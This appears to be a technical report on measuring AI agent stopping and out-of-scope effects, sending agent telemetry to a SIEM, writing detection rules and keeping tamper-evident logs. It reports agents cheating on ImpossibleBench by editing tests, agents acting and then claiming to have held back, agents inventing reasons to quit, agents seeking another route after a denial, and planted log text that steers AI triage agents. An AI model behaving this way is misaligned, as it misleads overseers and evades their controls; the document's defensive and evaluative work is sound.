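Each ending has a hazard, the chance that it happens at a given attempt if the run has lasted that long. The hazard is *s* for authorised completion, *g* for a safe stop and *e* for an out-of-scope effect. The hazards compete because an agent that stops at attempt 10 can't do harm at attempt 11.

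If the hazards are constant, the chance that a run ends at any given attempt is *h* = *s* + *g* + *e*. The run survives the first *t* − 1 attempts with probability (1 − *h*)ᵗ⁻¹, so the chance of an out-of-scope effect at exactly attempt *t* is *e*(1 − *h*)ᵗ⁻¹. Adding these up from attempt 1 to attempt *K* gives the chance of an out-of-scope effect within the limit:

*F*(*K*) = (*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ].

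Replacing *e* with *g* in the fraction *e* / *h* gives the chance of a safe stop.

Suppose supplier 7 has closed the account on file. The agent can't pay invoice 7 without changing the bank details, which it isn't authorised to do, so *s* = 0. Suppose also that *e* = 0.01 and the limit is 50 attempts.

| Hazard of a safe stop (*g*) | Out-of-scope effect | Safe stop | Still running after 50 attempts |
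|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| 0.04 | 18% | 74% | 8% |

With no limit, the agent that never stops would be certain to cause an out-of-scope effect eventually. The other agent's chance of causing one levels off at *e* / *h* = 20%.

The same formula gives the largest number of attempts that keeps the risk at or below a tolerance ε:

*K*max = ln(1 − ε*h* / *e*) / ln(1 − *h*), rounded down.

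At a tolerance of 20%, the agent that never stops can make 22 attempts, while the agent that is willing to stop can make any number. At a tolerance of 5%, both can make only five. Willingness to stop gives little protection in the first few attempts because the agent has had few chances to stop.

The stop rate can change a lot even if the agent's hazards don't. With *g* = 0.04 and *e* = 0.01 on the impossible invoice, the agent stops in 32% of runs if the limit is 10 attempts and in 74% if it is 50. On ordinary invoices, where it might have *s* = 0.10, it stops in only 27% of runs even with a limit of 50, because it usually finishes first. A company that raised the limit or gave the agent harder work would see more stops even if the agent itself had not changed.

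Constant hazards are a strong assumption. An agent may become more likely to break a rule after its permitted options have failed, or more likely to give up. Suppose an agent that never stops has *e* = 0.001 for the first 40 attempts and *e* = 0.05 for the last ten. Its risk over 50 attempts is 42%, close to the 39% in the table. Over 40 attempts its risk is 4%, but a constant hazard of 0.01 would give 33%. Bouke therefore warns against using a rate measured at one limit to predict the rate at another.

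### Trying and succeeding

Bouke splits the hazard of an out-of-scope effect into two parts:

*e* = *a* × *b*,

where *a* is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt and *b* is the chance that the environment lets it through. If the agent tries something forbidden at 5% of attempts and one in five gets through, *e* is 0.01. An agent that tries at 1% of attempts in an environment that blocks nothing has the same *e*.

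The invoice agent's request for a new payee was an out-of-scope attempt, and the policy blocked it. If the company had installed that policy the day before, out-of-scope effects might have fallen sharply even though the agent hadn't changed. Bouke regards *b* as mostly the operator's job, through permissions and isolation, and *a* and *g* as mostly the model developer's. These responsibilities overlap, because what an agent tries depends on which tools it has and what has already been refused.

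Bouke cites two experiments that show the difference. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but carried them out in only 41%. In the other, agents with weakened constraints caused out-of-scope effects in 62% of runs, and restoring the original constraints reduced this to zero. The tools for causing harm still worked, so the drop came entirely from *a*.

### What the logs must hold

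To estimate these quantities, the company first has to decide whether an attempt is a tool call, a model call or a whole invoice, and use the same unit for every run. The invoice run has 15 tool calls and 16 model calls, but the agent started work on only seven invoices, so a hazard of 0.01 per tool call is very different from 0.01 per invoice.

The log must also record blocked attempts separately from effects. A log of effects alone gives *e* but not *a* or *b*. The policy decision records described earlier supply the blocked attempts, as long as every forbidden action passes through an enforcement point.

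If a run exhausts its budget, statisticians call it censored, because how it would have ended is unknown. The analyst should count the attempts it made but not assign it an ending.

For example, suppose 200 runs on impossible invoices have a limit of 10 attempts each. They make 1,600 attempts in total, and 64 runs end in a safe stop, 16 in an out-of-scope effect and 120 at the limit. The hazards are

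*g* = 64 / 1,600 = 0.04 and *e* = 16 / 1,600 = 0.01.

An analyst who ignored censoring could get three stop rates from the same log. Counting the exhausted runs as failures to stop gives 32%, leaving them out gives 80%, and counting them as stops gives 92%.

If the hazards aren't constant, the analyst can calculate a separate hazard for each attempt number by dividing the events at that attempt by the number of runs that reached it. This works only if the limit was fixed in advance. If an operator shuts down runs that look dangerous, the remaining runs are unusually safe, and the estimates will be too low. Bouke gives such shutdowns their own hazard.

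The log should also record whether the agent was told its attempt limit. An agent told that it has three attempts left may behave differently from one that isn't, so its measured chance of stopping at each attempt it reaches may not apply under another limit.

### Few evaluations record enough

Bouke checked 102 evaluations of agents, published between January 2025 and September 2026, for this information.

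| What the evaluation records | Number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope effects or broken task rules | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Both of these as full outcomes | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from effects | 11 fully, 12 partly |
| Exhausted budgets separately from failures | 10 fully, 10 partly |
| Whether the agent knew its budget | 10 |
| Step-by-step records, released to other researchers | 20 fully, 6 partly |

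Another 79 evaluations did not separate exhausted budgets from failures. No evaluation released everything needed to estimate the full model. A study of reasoning effort came closest. It released 840 runs and counted exhausted budgets and blocked attempts separately, but it didn't record stopping as an outcome. The evaluations also used 17 different units of attempt, from tool calls to minutes, so their rates can't be compared directly.

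The exact counts are uncertain because many papers were ambiguous. Two people who coded the same sample agreed on whether safe stopping was an outcome at all in 87% of evaluations, but on matters such as exhaustion in only 73–77%. The figure of 79 also includes papers that didn't mention the distinction. Counting every partial or unclear answer as a yes would raise the 26 to 38, still fewer than half. Bouke designed the questions around his own model, and an evaluation can be useful for its own purpose without answering them. But the published literature clearly contains much more data on agents breaking rules than on agents stopping.

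### Two experiments from 2025

Both experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the measured stop rates are out of date, but the experiments' designs still show what a stop rate can leave out.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 scenarios in which the user's instructions left out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. It compared an ordinary prompt with one that mentioned the option to quit and one that listed situations in which the agent must quit.

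The list of situations raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Mentioning the option to stop without the list raised safety by only 0.17. In the Bitcoin example, an agent with that option noticed the ambiguity and sent the money anyway.

The study's design favours quitting. Every scenario was missing information, so the researchers couldn't measure how often agents would quit a task they should have finished. An agent that quit before making any risky call got the full 3 points for safety. Qwen3-32B simulated the tools and also judged the agents.

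The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because slight gains by the openly available models offset larger losses by the commercial ones. The six commercial models, which quit more often than most of the others, lost about 0.10 on average, and GPT-4o lost 0.31.

The quit rate is a poor measure of safety. With the strictest prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks and GPT-5 quit 12%, but their safety scores were close, at 2.22 and 2.11. GPT-5 was also much more helpful, scoring 1.91 to Claude's 1.03.

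In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took existing programming tasks and changed the automated tests to contradict the written instructions. They told coding agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed must have cheated, for example by editing a test or writing code to recognise it.

On one set of 349 such tasks that involved repairing large programs, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in 49%. The agents already had instructions in the prompt to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, but the harness kept returning failed submissions for another attempt. When the researchers added a command that flagged the task for a human and ended the run immediately, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

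The result suggests that telling an agent to stop may do little unless the harness also gives it a way out. However, Bouke points out that the benchmark didn't record the flags as a separate outcome. The lower cheating rate fits a rise in *g*, but the new option could also have made the agents less likely to try cheating. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly, so the agents can't have abandoned many tasks they would otherwise have solved.

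They also found that allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. They suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. The rise alone doesn't show this, because more attempts would raise the rate even if the chance of cheating on each attempt stayed the same.

### Testing both sides of the decision

An evaluation that contains only tasks an agent should stop can't distinguish good judgement from a habit of stopping. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in a pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to proceed. For the invoice agent, both tasks in a pair might have the same invoice, but in one of them the emails would include a request to change the supplier's bank account.

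An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the sound task and refuses or asks a question on the altered one. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models, passed 59.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, but they behaved differently. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the sound tasks and held back correctly on 65.4% of the altered ones. For Opus, the figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus would therefore have the higher stop rate, partly because it was better at spotting problems and partly because it failed more of the sound tasks. Some of those failures may not have been needless stops, since a model could also fail by not carrying out the required action.

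Averaged across the models, agents acted correctly on 80.6% of sound tasks and held back correctly on 59.1% of altered ones. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't generally better at stopping when they should. The models were no more careful with tasks that changed data than with tasks that only involved retrieving information. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned evidence of the problem to the agent.

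Liu and colleagues also looked at what the agents did on the altered tasks:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and told the user | 59.9% |
| Proceeded as if nothing was wrong | 19.7% |
| Held back without telling the user | 17.8% |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

In a log that counts runs without a forbidden action, the silent halts would appear as successes, although the user might not learn of the problem for days. Counting refusal messages instead would include agents that had already acted, such as those that cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

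Three models each requested a $5 million bank transfer that they should have held back. The transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. In Bouke's terms, the agents made the attempt, and *b* was zero by luck. A count of completed transfers would have missed all three attempts.

Each model tried each task only once, and GPT-5.4 judged the agents' messages although it was also one of the models tested. Software generated the tasks, but three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94–98% of them well designed. Newer models have come out since the test, so the scores may not describe today's best agents.

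### Two readings of a rising stop rate

The rise in the invoice agent's stop rate from 5% to 6.5% could come from better judgement or from needless stops. Suppose the agent does 1,000 runs a month, 50 of which contain a suspicious request that a careful employee would query.

| | Stops in 50 suspicious runs | Stops in 950 ordinary runs | Stop rate | Suspicious runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 30 | 20 | 5% | 20 |
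| October, better judgement | 45 | 20 | 6.5% | 5 |
| October, needless halting | 30 | 35 | 6.5% | 20 |

Extra stops are the strongest evidence of better judgement when they occur where the risk is. Anthropic similarly argues that Claude Code has some awareness of its own uncertainty, because it asks for clarification more often on complex tasks. But complex tasks probably also take more steps and are harder to finish. An agent with the same *g* at every step would also stop more often on them, even if it chose where to stop at random.

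To find out which reading is right, the company can start with the resolutions in its stop events. Someone should judge whether each stop was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time. Actual fraud is a poor test, because it is sensible to ask about a change of bank even if it turns out to be genuine. In the table, 45 of the 65 stops (69%) would be reasonable if the agent is showing better judgement, and 30 (46%) if it is halting needlessly.

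The resolutions don't cover suspicious runs that the agent missed, because those runs have no stop event. As with allowed actions, the company should check everything in the riskiest group, which here is every run where the agent read an email about bank details.

Anyone comparing stop rates between months should check that the work hasn't changed. If October had 75 suspicious runs instead of 50, the September agent would have stopped more often that month without any improvement. Running both versions of the agent on the same paired tasks, with the same limit, avoids this problem.

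Whether an agent stops too often also depends on what stops and missed frauds cost. Suppose a stop costs the company $50 in staff time and delay, and a missed fraud costs $9,400. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 50 / 9,400, or about one in 188. The agent might therefore not be stopping too often even if most stops were false alarms. The calculation assumes that the manager investigates each stop properly, which becomes less likely as the number of questions grows.

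### Rewarding the count

If the company made the stop rate a target, it could get more stops without any gain in safety. The team that runs the agent could tell it to ask about every invoice. A developer who rewarded stops in training could produce an agent that invents reasons to give up, as Mythos 5 did in some training episodes. An agent that quit every task immediately would get the maximum on a safety score like the one Bonagiri and colleagues used.

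Even if the company counted a stop only when the agent asked a human a clear question and took no further actions, it would still be rewarding an agent that asks unnecessarily.

If a manager counts it as a failure each time an agent stops to ask a question, the team has a reason to make the agent guess instead. Many benchmarks create a similar incentive by scoring only completed tasks, because an agent that asks a sensible question gets the same zero as one that fails.

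The paired score is a better target because the agent can't raise it by always acting or always stopping. The score can still mislead if developers train on the published tasks and the agent learns to recognise them. Liu and colleagues built software that generates new environments and pairs, so a tester can use tasks the agent hasn't seen. The company should also keep the rates for sound and altered tasks separate, since an agent that misses frauds can get the same paired score as one that leaves suppliers unpaid.

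## Sending agent telemetry to a SIEM and writing detections

The company's security team can compare the invoice agent's records with other logs, such as the mail server's, only if those records reach the SIEM in a searchable form.

### From the harness to an analyst

Decision d-107, the refused change of payee, would pass through six steps:

1. **Export.** The harness sends the record using OTLP, OpenTelemetry's protocol for moving telemetry.
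2. **Collection.** A collector checks that the sender may submit logs, removes fields the security team shouldn't see, and forwards the rest.
3. **Mapping.** The SIEM converts the record's fields to its own names and types.
4. **Joining.** The SIEM adds related entries from the staff directory and from mail, cloud and network logs.
5. **Detection.** A rule compares the record with others and raises an alert if they match a pattern.
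6. **Response.** An analyst reads the alert, opens the trace and acts, for example by blocking a sender or suspending a permission.

Elastic, which sells search and security software, has published a working version of the early steps. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how the company's security team collects events from Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app that can read files, run code and use services such as Slack. Both agents run on employees' computers and send events to a gateway, a collector that the team operates. The gateway checks an access token, labels each event by product and writes it to Elasticsearch, Elastic's database. Customers of Elastic's cloud service can send events straight to the database.

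By default, Elasticsearch stores OpenTelemetry attributes as keywords, which it can filter but not add up, so the team had to remap costs, durations and token counts as numbers. Tool arguments arrived as one long string, so the team wrote a step to split them into searchable parts. The team plans to give MCP server names, tool names and shell commands their own fields later to support detection rules.

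### What Claude Code and Cowork send

Niemi lists the same five event types for both products. Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code describes more detail for each.

| Event | What it records, according to Niemi | Detail in the current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | What the user asked | Also covers turns that Claude Code starts on its own |
| `api_request` | Model, cost, tokens, delay | Which part of the program made the request |
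| `api_error` | Error message, status code | Number of attempts before Claude Code gave up |
| `tool_decision` | Whether approval was automatic or from the user | Rejections, permission mode, verdict of the automatic safety classifier |
| `tool_result` | Tool, success or failure, duration | Absent if the call was rejected |

Claude Code now sends 27 event types, including logins, compactions, changes of permission mode and connections to MCP servers. None of them marks the end of the main agent's run or a stop the agent initiated, so a company that wants stop events has to write its own. Anthropic lists six event types for Cowork, which now also reports the model's text replies.

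The defaults for sensitive content have changed too. Claude Code still leaves out prompts and tool arguments unless someone turns them on. Niemi reports that Cowork includes full details automatically, but current versions of Cowork send only metadata unless a setting on each device enables more. Some older versions still send content when that setting is unset, so a company with a mix of versions could receive shell commands from some laptops and not others.

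Other changes can break a pipeline without causing an error. Elastic's published gateway configuration recognises events from a service called `claude-code`. Sessions that start in the desktop app's Code tab now use the name `claude-code-desktop`, so the gateway wouldn't label their events, and those events would miss the team's field mappings. Claude Code puts the prompt's text in two fields, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, so a filter that removes only `prompt` would leave the text in `prompt_text`. For a few versions, Claude Code sent a `safety_event` that could include the source of the rule behind a refusal. Anthropic has since withdrawn the event, and a detection that relied on it would stop firing.

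Developers may also be able to turn off the telemetry that monitors them. An administrator can lock the address that receives the events, and Claude Code then removes any other address a developer has set. But unless the administrator also locks the setting that selects an exporter, a developer or a settings file in a downloaded code repository can disable the event log. The security team should investigate any computer that stops sending events. It can also check that the company's regular test refusal reaches the SIEM, which would expose several of these faults.

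### Joining events to people and machines

Claude Code events normally include the email address and account id of the developer who started the session. A SIEM can match these with the staff directory to find the developer's department, manager and usual permissions.

These fields are missing when Claude Code signs in with an API key or runs through another company's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock. The events then identify only the session and the installation, and an administrator has to add the user's name. When people use Claude from a shared Slack channel, it acts under one identity for the whole organisation, and Anthropic warns companies not to rely on the user fields to identify who made a request.

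The invoice agent's records should name both the agent and the accounts manager who authorised the job. The agent should have its own account in each system it uses. The SIEM could then find that account in cloud logs and flag its use from an unfamiliar machine. Network logs could show whether the agent's machine had contacted the payment service without going through the gateway.

### The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework

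Products often use different names for the same thing. A guest post in VentureBeat gives the example of an employee who logs in from San Francisco at 10:00 and opens a cloud resource from New York at 10:02. Those two entries suggest a leaked password, but a SIEM can detect this only if it can match both to the same person.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is an open standard that gives security data common names. It sorts events into classes, such as API Activity for calls to a service. Agbabian explains in *Elevating Security* that OCSF also has profiles, which add fields to existing classes. According to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, version 1.8.0 added a profile for AI operations in March 2026.

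The profile has one group of fields that describes the model and another, `message_context`, that describes the exchange. According to Tenzir, which makes software for processing security data, `message_context` includes token counts, a session id, and a role such as user, assistant, tool or agent. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, an unofficial edition of the schema, attaches the profile to three classes: API Activity, Datastore Activity and Process Activity. That edition was already using a development version of 1.9.0 in May 2026, so newer fields may exist.

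OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF*, a proposal from a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, records an agent's use of a tool as API Activity. On that approach, the refusal might look like this:

```
class                    API Activity (6003)
activity                 Agent Tool Use
time                     10:42:00.112
operation                change_payee
action                   denied
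message_context
  role                   Agent
  session id             conversation id of the invoice run
  service                payment service
company's own fields
  decision               d-107
  agent, principal       invoice-agent, accounts manager
  rule, policy version   payee-change, revision 31
  trace id               4f1c…
```

Neither group of AI fields has a field for recording a denial. OCSF does have a general field for the action a control took. Anomali's *OCSF Discovery Schema* documents it for a different class, and a company could use it here if its chosen class includes it. The rule and policy version go in fields the company defines itself.

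A stop event is harder to fit into OCSF because it isn't a call to a service, and the application lifecycle class would make it look as if someone had shut down a program. Until OCSF has a better option, the company can define its own event and keep the stop record's fields unchanged.

Searching for the word "agent" can also return the wrong results. As lmodel shows, OCSF's existing Agent object means a sensor installed on a computer, such as antivirus software, so a query for agents may return thousands of laptops but no invoice agent.

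AWS presents OCSF as a way to avoid writing custom parsers. That may be true for products that already support OCSF, but someone still has to map the telemetry from a company's own agent to it. Elastic's pipeline keeps Anthropic's names for most fields and doesn't use OCSF, so a company can start writing detections before adopting the standard.

### What to send and what to keep in the trace store

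A security team needs to know who acted, what they did and what a control prevented, but rarely needs the text of every prompt. Anthropic publishes a list that matches security questions to Claude Code events, and the table does the same for the invoice agent.

| Send to the SIEM | Invoice agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent, version and principal on every record | User and session fields, `auth` for logins |
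| Tool actions | Allowed decisions and their outcomes | `tool_result` |
| Denials | Decision d-107 | `tool_decision` with the value "reject" |
| Stops | Stop event s-1 | No event |
| Configuration changes | New policy versions, tools and permissions | `permission_mode_changed`, `plugin_installed`, `managed_settings_resolved` |

Prompts, replies, full tool results, model timings and records of state transfers can stay in the trace store, for the size and privacy reasons given earlier. The invoice run would send the SIEM 31 short records: 15 decisions, 15 outcomes and one stop event.

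Each of those records should carry the trace id, so an analyst who needs the email's text can find it from the alert. The harness should keep every trace that contains a denial or a stop, because sampling might otherwise remove it.

Anthropic documents separate export settings for Claude Code's metrics, events and traces, so a company can send events to the SIEM and traces elsewhere. When another program starts Claude Code and passes on its own trace context, each event includes a trace id, even with trace export turned off. Interactive sessions ignore trace context from outside, but an analyst can still match their events to spans by session id, which both include.

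### Four detections

Claude Code sends only raw events, and Anthropic leaves correlation and alerts to the SIEM. The rules below use the invoice agent's records, and their time limits and thresholds are starting points for each company to adjust.

**A denial followed by another route to the same resource**

```
WHEN    a policy denies an action on a resource
AND     the same run, one of its sub-agents, or a run that continues it
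        tries to change that resource through another tool or account
WITHIN  24 hours
UNLESS  a human approved the second attempt after the denial
THEN    raise a high-priority alert
```

This rule would catch an agent that responded to the refusal by editing the supplier database directly. It would trigger even if another control blocked this second attempt.

The hard part is recognising the resource. It may be "supplier 7" in the payment service and "vendor_0007" in the database, so the SIEM needs a table that links the names. The SIEM can also search for the value the agent was going to use. Decision d-107 contains a keyed hash of the new account number. If the harness hashes account numbers the same way for every tool, a later call with the same number will produce the same hash, so the SIEM can match the call to the decision without storing the number.

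The rule also depends on the order of events, so it should sort them by timestamp rather than by the counter on Claude Code events. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the counter restarts when someone resumes a session in a new process, although Panther, another SIEM vendor, describes it as always increasing within a session. A rule that sorts by the counter could put the second attempt before the denial and miss it.

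**A tool that this agent has never used before**

```
WHEN    an agent requests a tool that it hasn't requested in 90 days
UNLESS  someone approved adding that tool in the last 7 days
THEN    raise a low-priority alert,
        or a medium one if the tool can change data or move money
```

The invoice agent normally reads and pays invoices, so its first request for `change_payee` would trigger this rule. The SIEM has to check requests as well as completed calls, because a refused call never completes.

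With Claude Code's default settings, the rule would barely work for tools on MCP servers that users have added. Claude Code reports all of those tools under the name `mcp_tool`, so only the first use of any of them would register as a new tool in the SIEM. To get the real names, an administrator has to turn on detailed tool logging, which also sends the tools' arguments.

A new agent has no history, so every tool would trigger an alert in its first week. The company can start with the list of tools the agent is supposed to use.

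**A cluster of stops with one stated reason**

```
WHEN    at least 3 runs end in an agent-initiated stop
AND     their stop events have the same trigger
        and the same category of stated reason
WITHIN  2 hours
THEN    raise a medium-priority alert that lists the runs
```

Agents explain their stops in different words, so the SIEM can't compare the text directly. A stop tool can have the agent choose a category, such as "unverified bank details", and then explain in its own words, but the category is still the model's claim about why it stopped.

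The threshold depends on how often such stops happen by chance. Suppose the company normally has one a day, spread at random over eight working hours. The average for a two-hour block is then 0.25, and the chance of three or more is

1 − e^(−0.25) × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25²/2) ≈ 0.2%.

With four blocks a day, that is about two false alarms a year. Stops may also cluster when there is no attack. For example, an expired password could halt twenty agents in an hour, all for lack of access, and somebody would still have to fix the problem.

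**An effect with no matching agent record**

```
WHEN    a target system records a change made from the agent's account
AND     the agent's log has no allowed decision for that change
AFTER   waiting 30 minutes for late records
THEN    raise a high-priority alert
```

The auditor's comparison of decisions with effects, described earlier, may happen once a quarter. This rule does part of that comparison continuously, looking for effects that no decision explains. It can reveal an agent that bypassed its gateway or a thief using the agent's password.

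A rule that flags changes with no matching agent record works only if the agent has its own account. If a coding agent's tools log in as the developer, the target system can't distinguish the agent's changes from the developer's, and every edit made by hand would look like a missing record. A failed exporter will also trigger the rule. If fifty changes lack records and the records all stopped at 09:00, the analyst should check the collector first.

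### The invoice agent's alert

Suppose the sender of the suspicious email also wrote to the facilities, marketing and purchasing departments, which all use the same kind of agent. The agents in facilities and marketing were refused a change of payee and stopped, as the one in accounts did. The third stop triggers the cluster rule:

```
alert a-31               medium priority, 11:20
  rule                   3 stops, one stated reason, within 2 hours
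  stops                  10:42   accounts      s-1
                         10:58   facilities    s-2
                         11:19   marketing     s-3
  trigger                refusal of change_payee in all three
  reason category        unverified bank details
  added from other logs
    mail                 one outside sender wrote to all three, and to
                         purchasing
    staff directory      three different managers authorised the runs
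    payment service      no payments to the new account
    network              no direct connections to the payment service
  related alert          a-30, medium priority: change_payee never used
                         before by the accounts agent
  traces                 4f1c… and two others
```

The line about purchasing is the urgent one because that department is allowed to change bank details, so its agent's policy wouldn't refuse the request. The agent hasn't stopped and may not have reached the email yet. An analyst who saw this at 11:20 could hold all payee changes and block the sender, three hours before the accounts manager phoned the supplier. The hold is a configuration change and needs its own record, so that an auditor can later see why purchasing's agent stopped updating suppliers.

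### Why most alerts can be false

Even a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false alerts if violations are rare. Suppose the company has 100,000 runs, of which 10 contain a real violation. A rule catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. It then raises

- 10 × 0.90 = 9 real alerts, and
- 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts are real, or about one in 112. If each takes ten minutes to check, one analyst will need 168 hours to check them all, about a month of full-time work. By the end, the analyst will expect alerts to be false, which makes it easier to dismiss a real one.

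In general, if *p* is the share of runs with a violation, *r* the share of violations that the rule catches and *f* the share of harmless runs that it flags, the share of alerts that are real is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Catching every violation would barely help, because only 10 of the 1,010 alerts would be real. Reducing *f* to 0.1% would help much more, because the rule would then raise about 109 alerts, and one in 12 would be real. Even 1% may be optimistic. The general approval rules reached 29.3% on AgentDojo, a rate that would produce about 29,000 false alerts here.

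A sequence rule reduces *f* by requiring a second event. Denials are common, but few harmless runs will include both a denial and an attempt to reach the same resource by another route. Suppose the second event occurs in 80% of the real violations that the first rule flagged and in 1% of its false alarms.

| Method | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
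| Sequence of two events | 7 | 10 | 42% |
| One event, then an automatic check | 9 | 50 | 15% |

The sequence rule misses two more violations but leaves the analyst only 17 alerts to read. It works less well if the same cause produces both events. For example, if a faulty policy refuses normal work, agents may often try another tool for legitimate reasons. If 20% of the false alarms met the second condition, the analyst would have 200 false alerts for every 7 real ones.

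In staged review, a quick automated check removes obvious false alarms before a person sees them. For example, the SIEM could look up whether a human approved the action or whether the refusal was a scheduled test. The last row of the table shows the workload if this check keeps 95% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. The analyst then has about ten hours of work, and can spend longer on each alert and read the full trace.

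The check can also dismiss a real violation. Reading a random 50 of the roughly 950 dismissed alerts would almost certainly miss it, since there is probably at most one to find. A better test is to plant known violations and see whether the check dismisses them.

Grouping alerts by cause also saves work. The 240 refusals of supplier names with accents should reach the analyst as one alert with a count. A sudden rise in refusals may also come from a fault in the control itself. Anthropic notes that when Claude Code's safety classifier fails partway through a check, the event may show a block, so a partial outage can look like a surge in forbidden actions.

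### When log text misleads another AI system

Security teams increasingly use AI to read alerts. AWS describes a system in which one agent directs others that fetch instructions for handling incidents, gather business context and analyse logs. Whatever the logs contain then enters those agents' prompts.

Some of that text comes from people the company has no reason to trust. A web server, for example, logs the addresses visitors request, so a stranger can put a sentence in the log by requesting an address that contains it. Agents can pass on such text too. The fraudulent email might include the line "Security has verified this change and closed the case." If the invoice agent quoted that line in its reason for stopping, the stop event would contain it, and an AI that sorts alerts might believe it.

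Shah and Kathrotia cite a study showing that manipulated telemetry can steer AI agents that run IT operations. Such an agent may read a planted message as a diagnosis and apply the fix it suggests. An attacker can plant the message by getting an ordinary program to log it, without access to the agent or permission to edit the log.

Most of a log's structure is hard for an outsider to control. The times, ids, decisions and rule names in the invoice agent's records all come from the company's own software. To protect an AI system that reads the records, the collector can first replace free text, such as stated reasons and error messages, with a placeholder and keep the original for human analysts. The AI system will then miss some useful evidence, because the free text sometimes contains the best clue.

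If the AI needs the text, the harness should label where it came from, and the AI should have limited power to act on it. Shah and Kathrotia describe permission systems in which a model extracts specific facts and fixed rules make the decision. Similarly, an AI could report that the email contains a claim of approval, and ordinary code could look for the approval record. The AI could move an alert up or down the queue, but only a person could close it.

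Protecting the text doesn't prevent flooding, in which an attacker causes so many events that the real one gets lost or the log runs out of space. Shah and Kathrotia leave this problem open. A collector can reduce the damage by giving denials and stops their own queue and by replacing repeated events with one entry and a count. An attacker can defeat the grouping by varying each event slightly, so a sudden jump in volume should raise its own alert.

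## Keeping the record intact, complete and lawful

The checks and detections described so far assume that the log still holds what the harness wrote, but the agent, an intruder or the operator could alter or delete records. An agent that can run shell commands might delete a log file to free disk space. An intruder might tamper with the log to hide a break-in, and the operator might do so to hide a mistake. The operator is the hardest to guard against because it controls the storage, the backups and the software that writes the records.

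### Write isolation

Write isolation means keeping the log where the agent can't change it, as Shah and Kathrotia do with their transfer records. For the invoice agent, this could mean keeping the log on a separate machine that the agent's tools have no password for. The harness's account could add entries but not change or delete them. Some storage products also offer a write-once mode, which blocks every change until a set date.

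An intruder who takes over the harness can still add false entries, because the harness has permission to add entries. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) accept this limit in *Agent Flight Recorder*, which presents a tamper-evident log for agents. Their design protects entries written before the takeover but can't guarantee that later ones are true. Shah and Kathrotia exclude both a compromised harness and an operator who rewrites the store from their trust model.

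Write isolation also gives an outsider nothing to check, so a supplier in a dispute would have to trust the company's description of its own permissions.

### The hash chain

Changing one character of a text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(entryᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁),

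where *H* computes the hash and ‖ means joining the two together. The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues start their chain from the fixed word "GENESIS".

The three lineage records for the refused change of payee form part of such a chain. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | The email arrives, trust: low | 5be1… | c07a… |
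| 43 | The harness builds prompt 15 | c07a… | 1e94… |
| 44 | `change_payee`: denied | 1e94… | 8d3b… |

Suppose someone later changes the trust label in record 42 to "high", so that the agent's request looks more reasonable. An auditor who recomputes the hashes will find this:

```
record 42    own hash is now 62fe…
record 43    previous hash is still c07a…    mismatch
record 44    previous hash is still 1e94…    matches record 43
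```

The forger can put 62fe… into record 43, but that changes record 43's own hash and breaks the link to record 44. To hide the edit, the forger has to recompute every later hash in the log.

The auditor's program must also turn each record into the same bytes as the harness did. JSON, a common text format for logs, lets a program write the same amount as 9400 or 9400.0 and put fields in any order. Either difference would change the hash and look like tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with deterministic CBOR, a stricter format that allows only one way to write each record.

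A chain by itself does not protect the end of the log. Nothing follows the newest entry, so someone can change or remove it without breaking a link. A forger can also delete everything from record 44 onwards, and records 1 to 43 will still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues claim that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor knows from another source where the log should end.

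The other weakness is that anyone who can rewrite the whole log can rebuild the chain. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, writing a chained entry took about 48 microseconds, so rebuilding a million entries would take less than a minute. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each writer also sign its entries with a secret key. This stops an intruder who doesn't have the key, but the operator has it and could still rewrite the log.

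### Lodging the newest hash with an outsider

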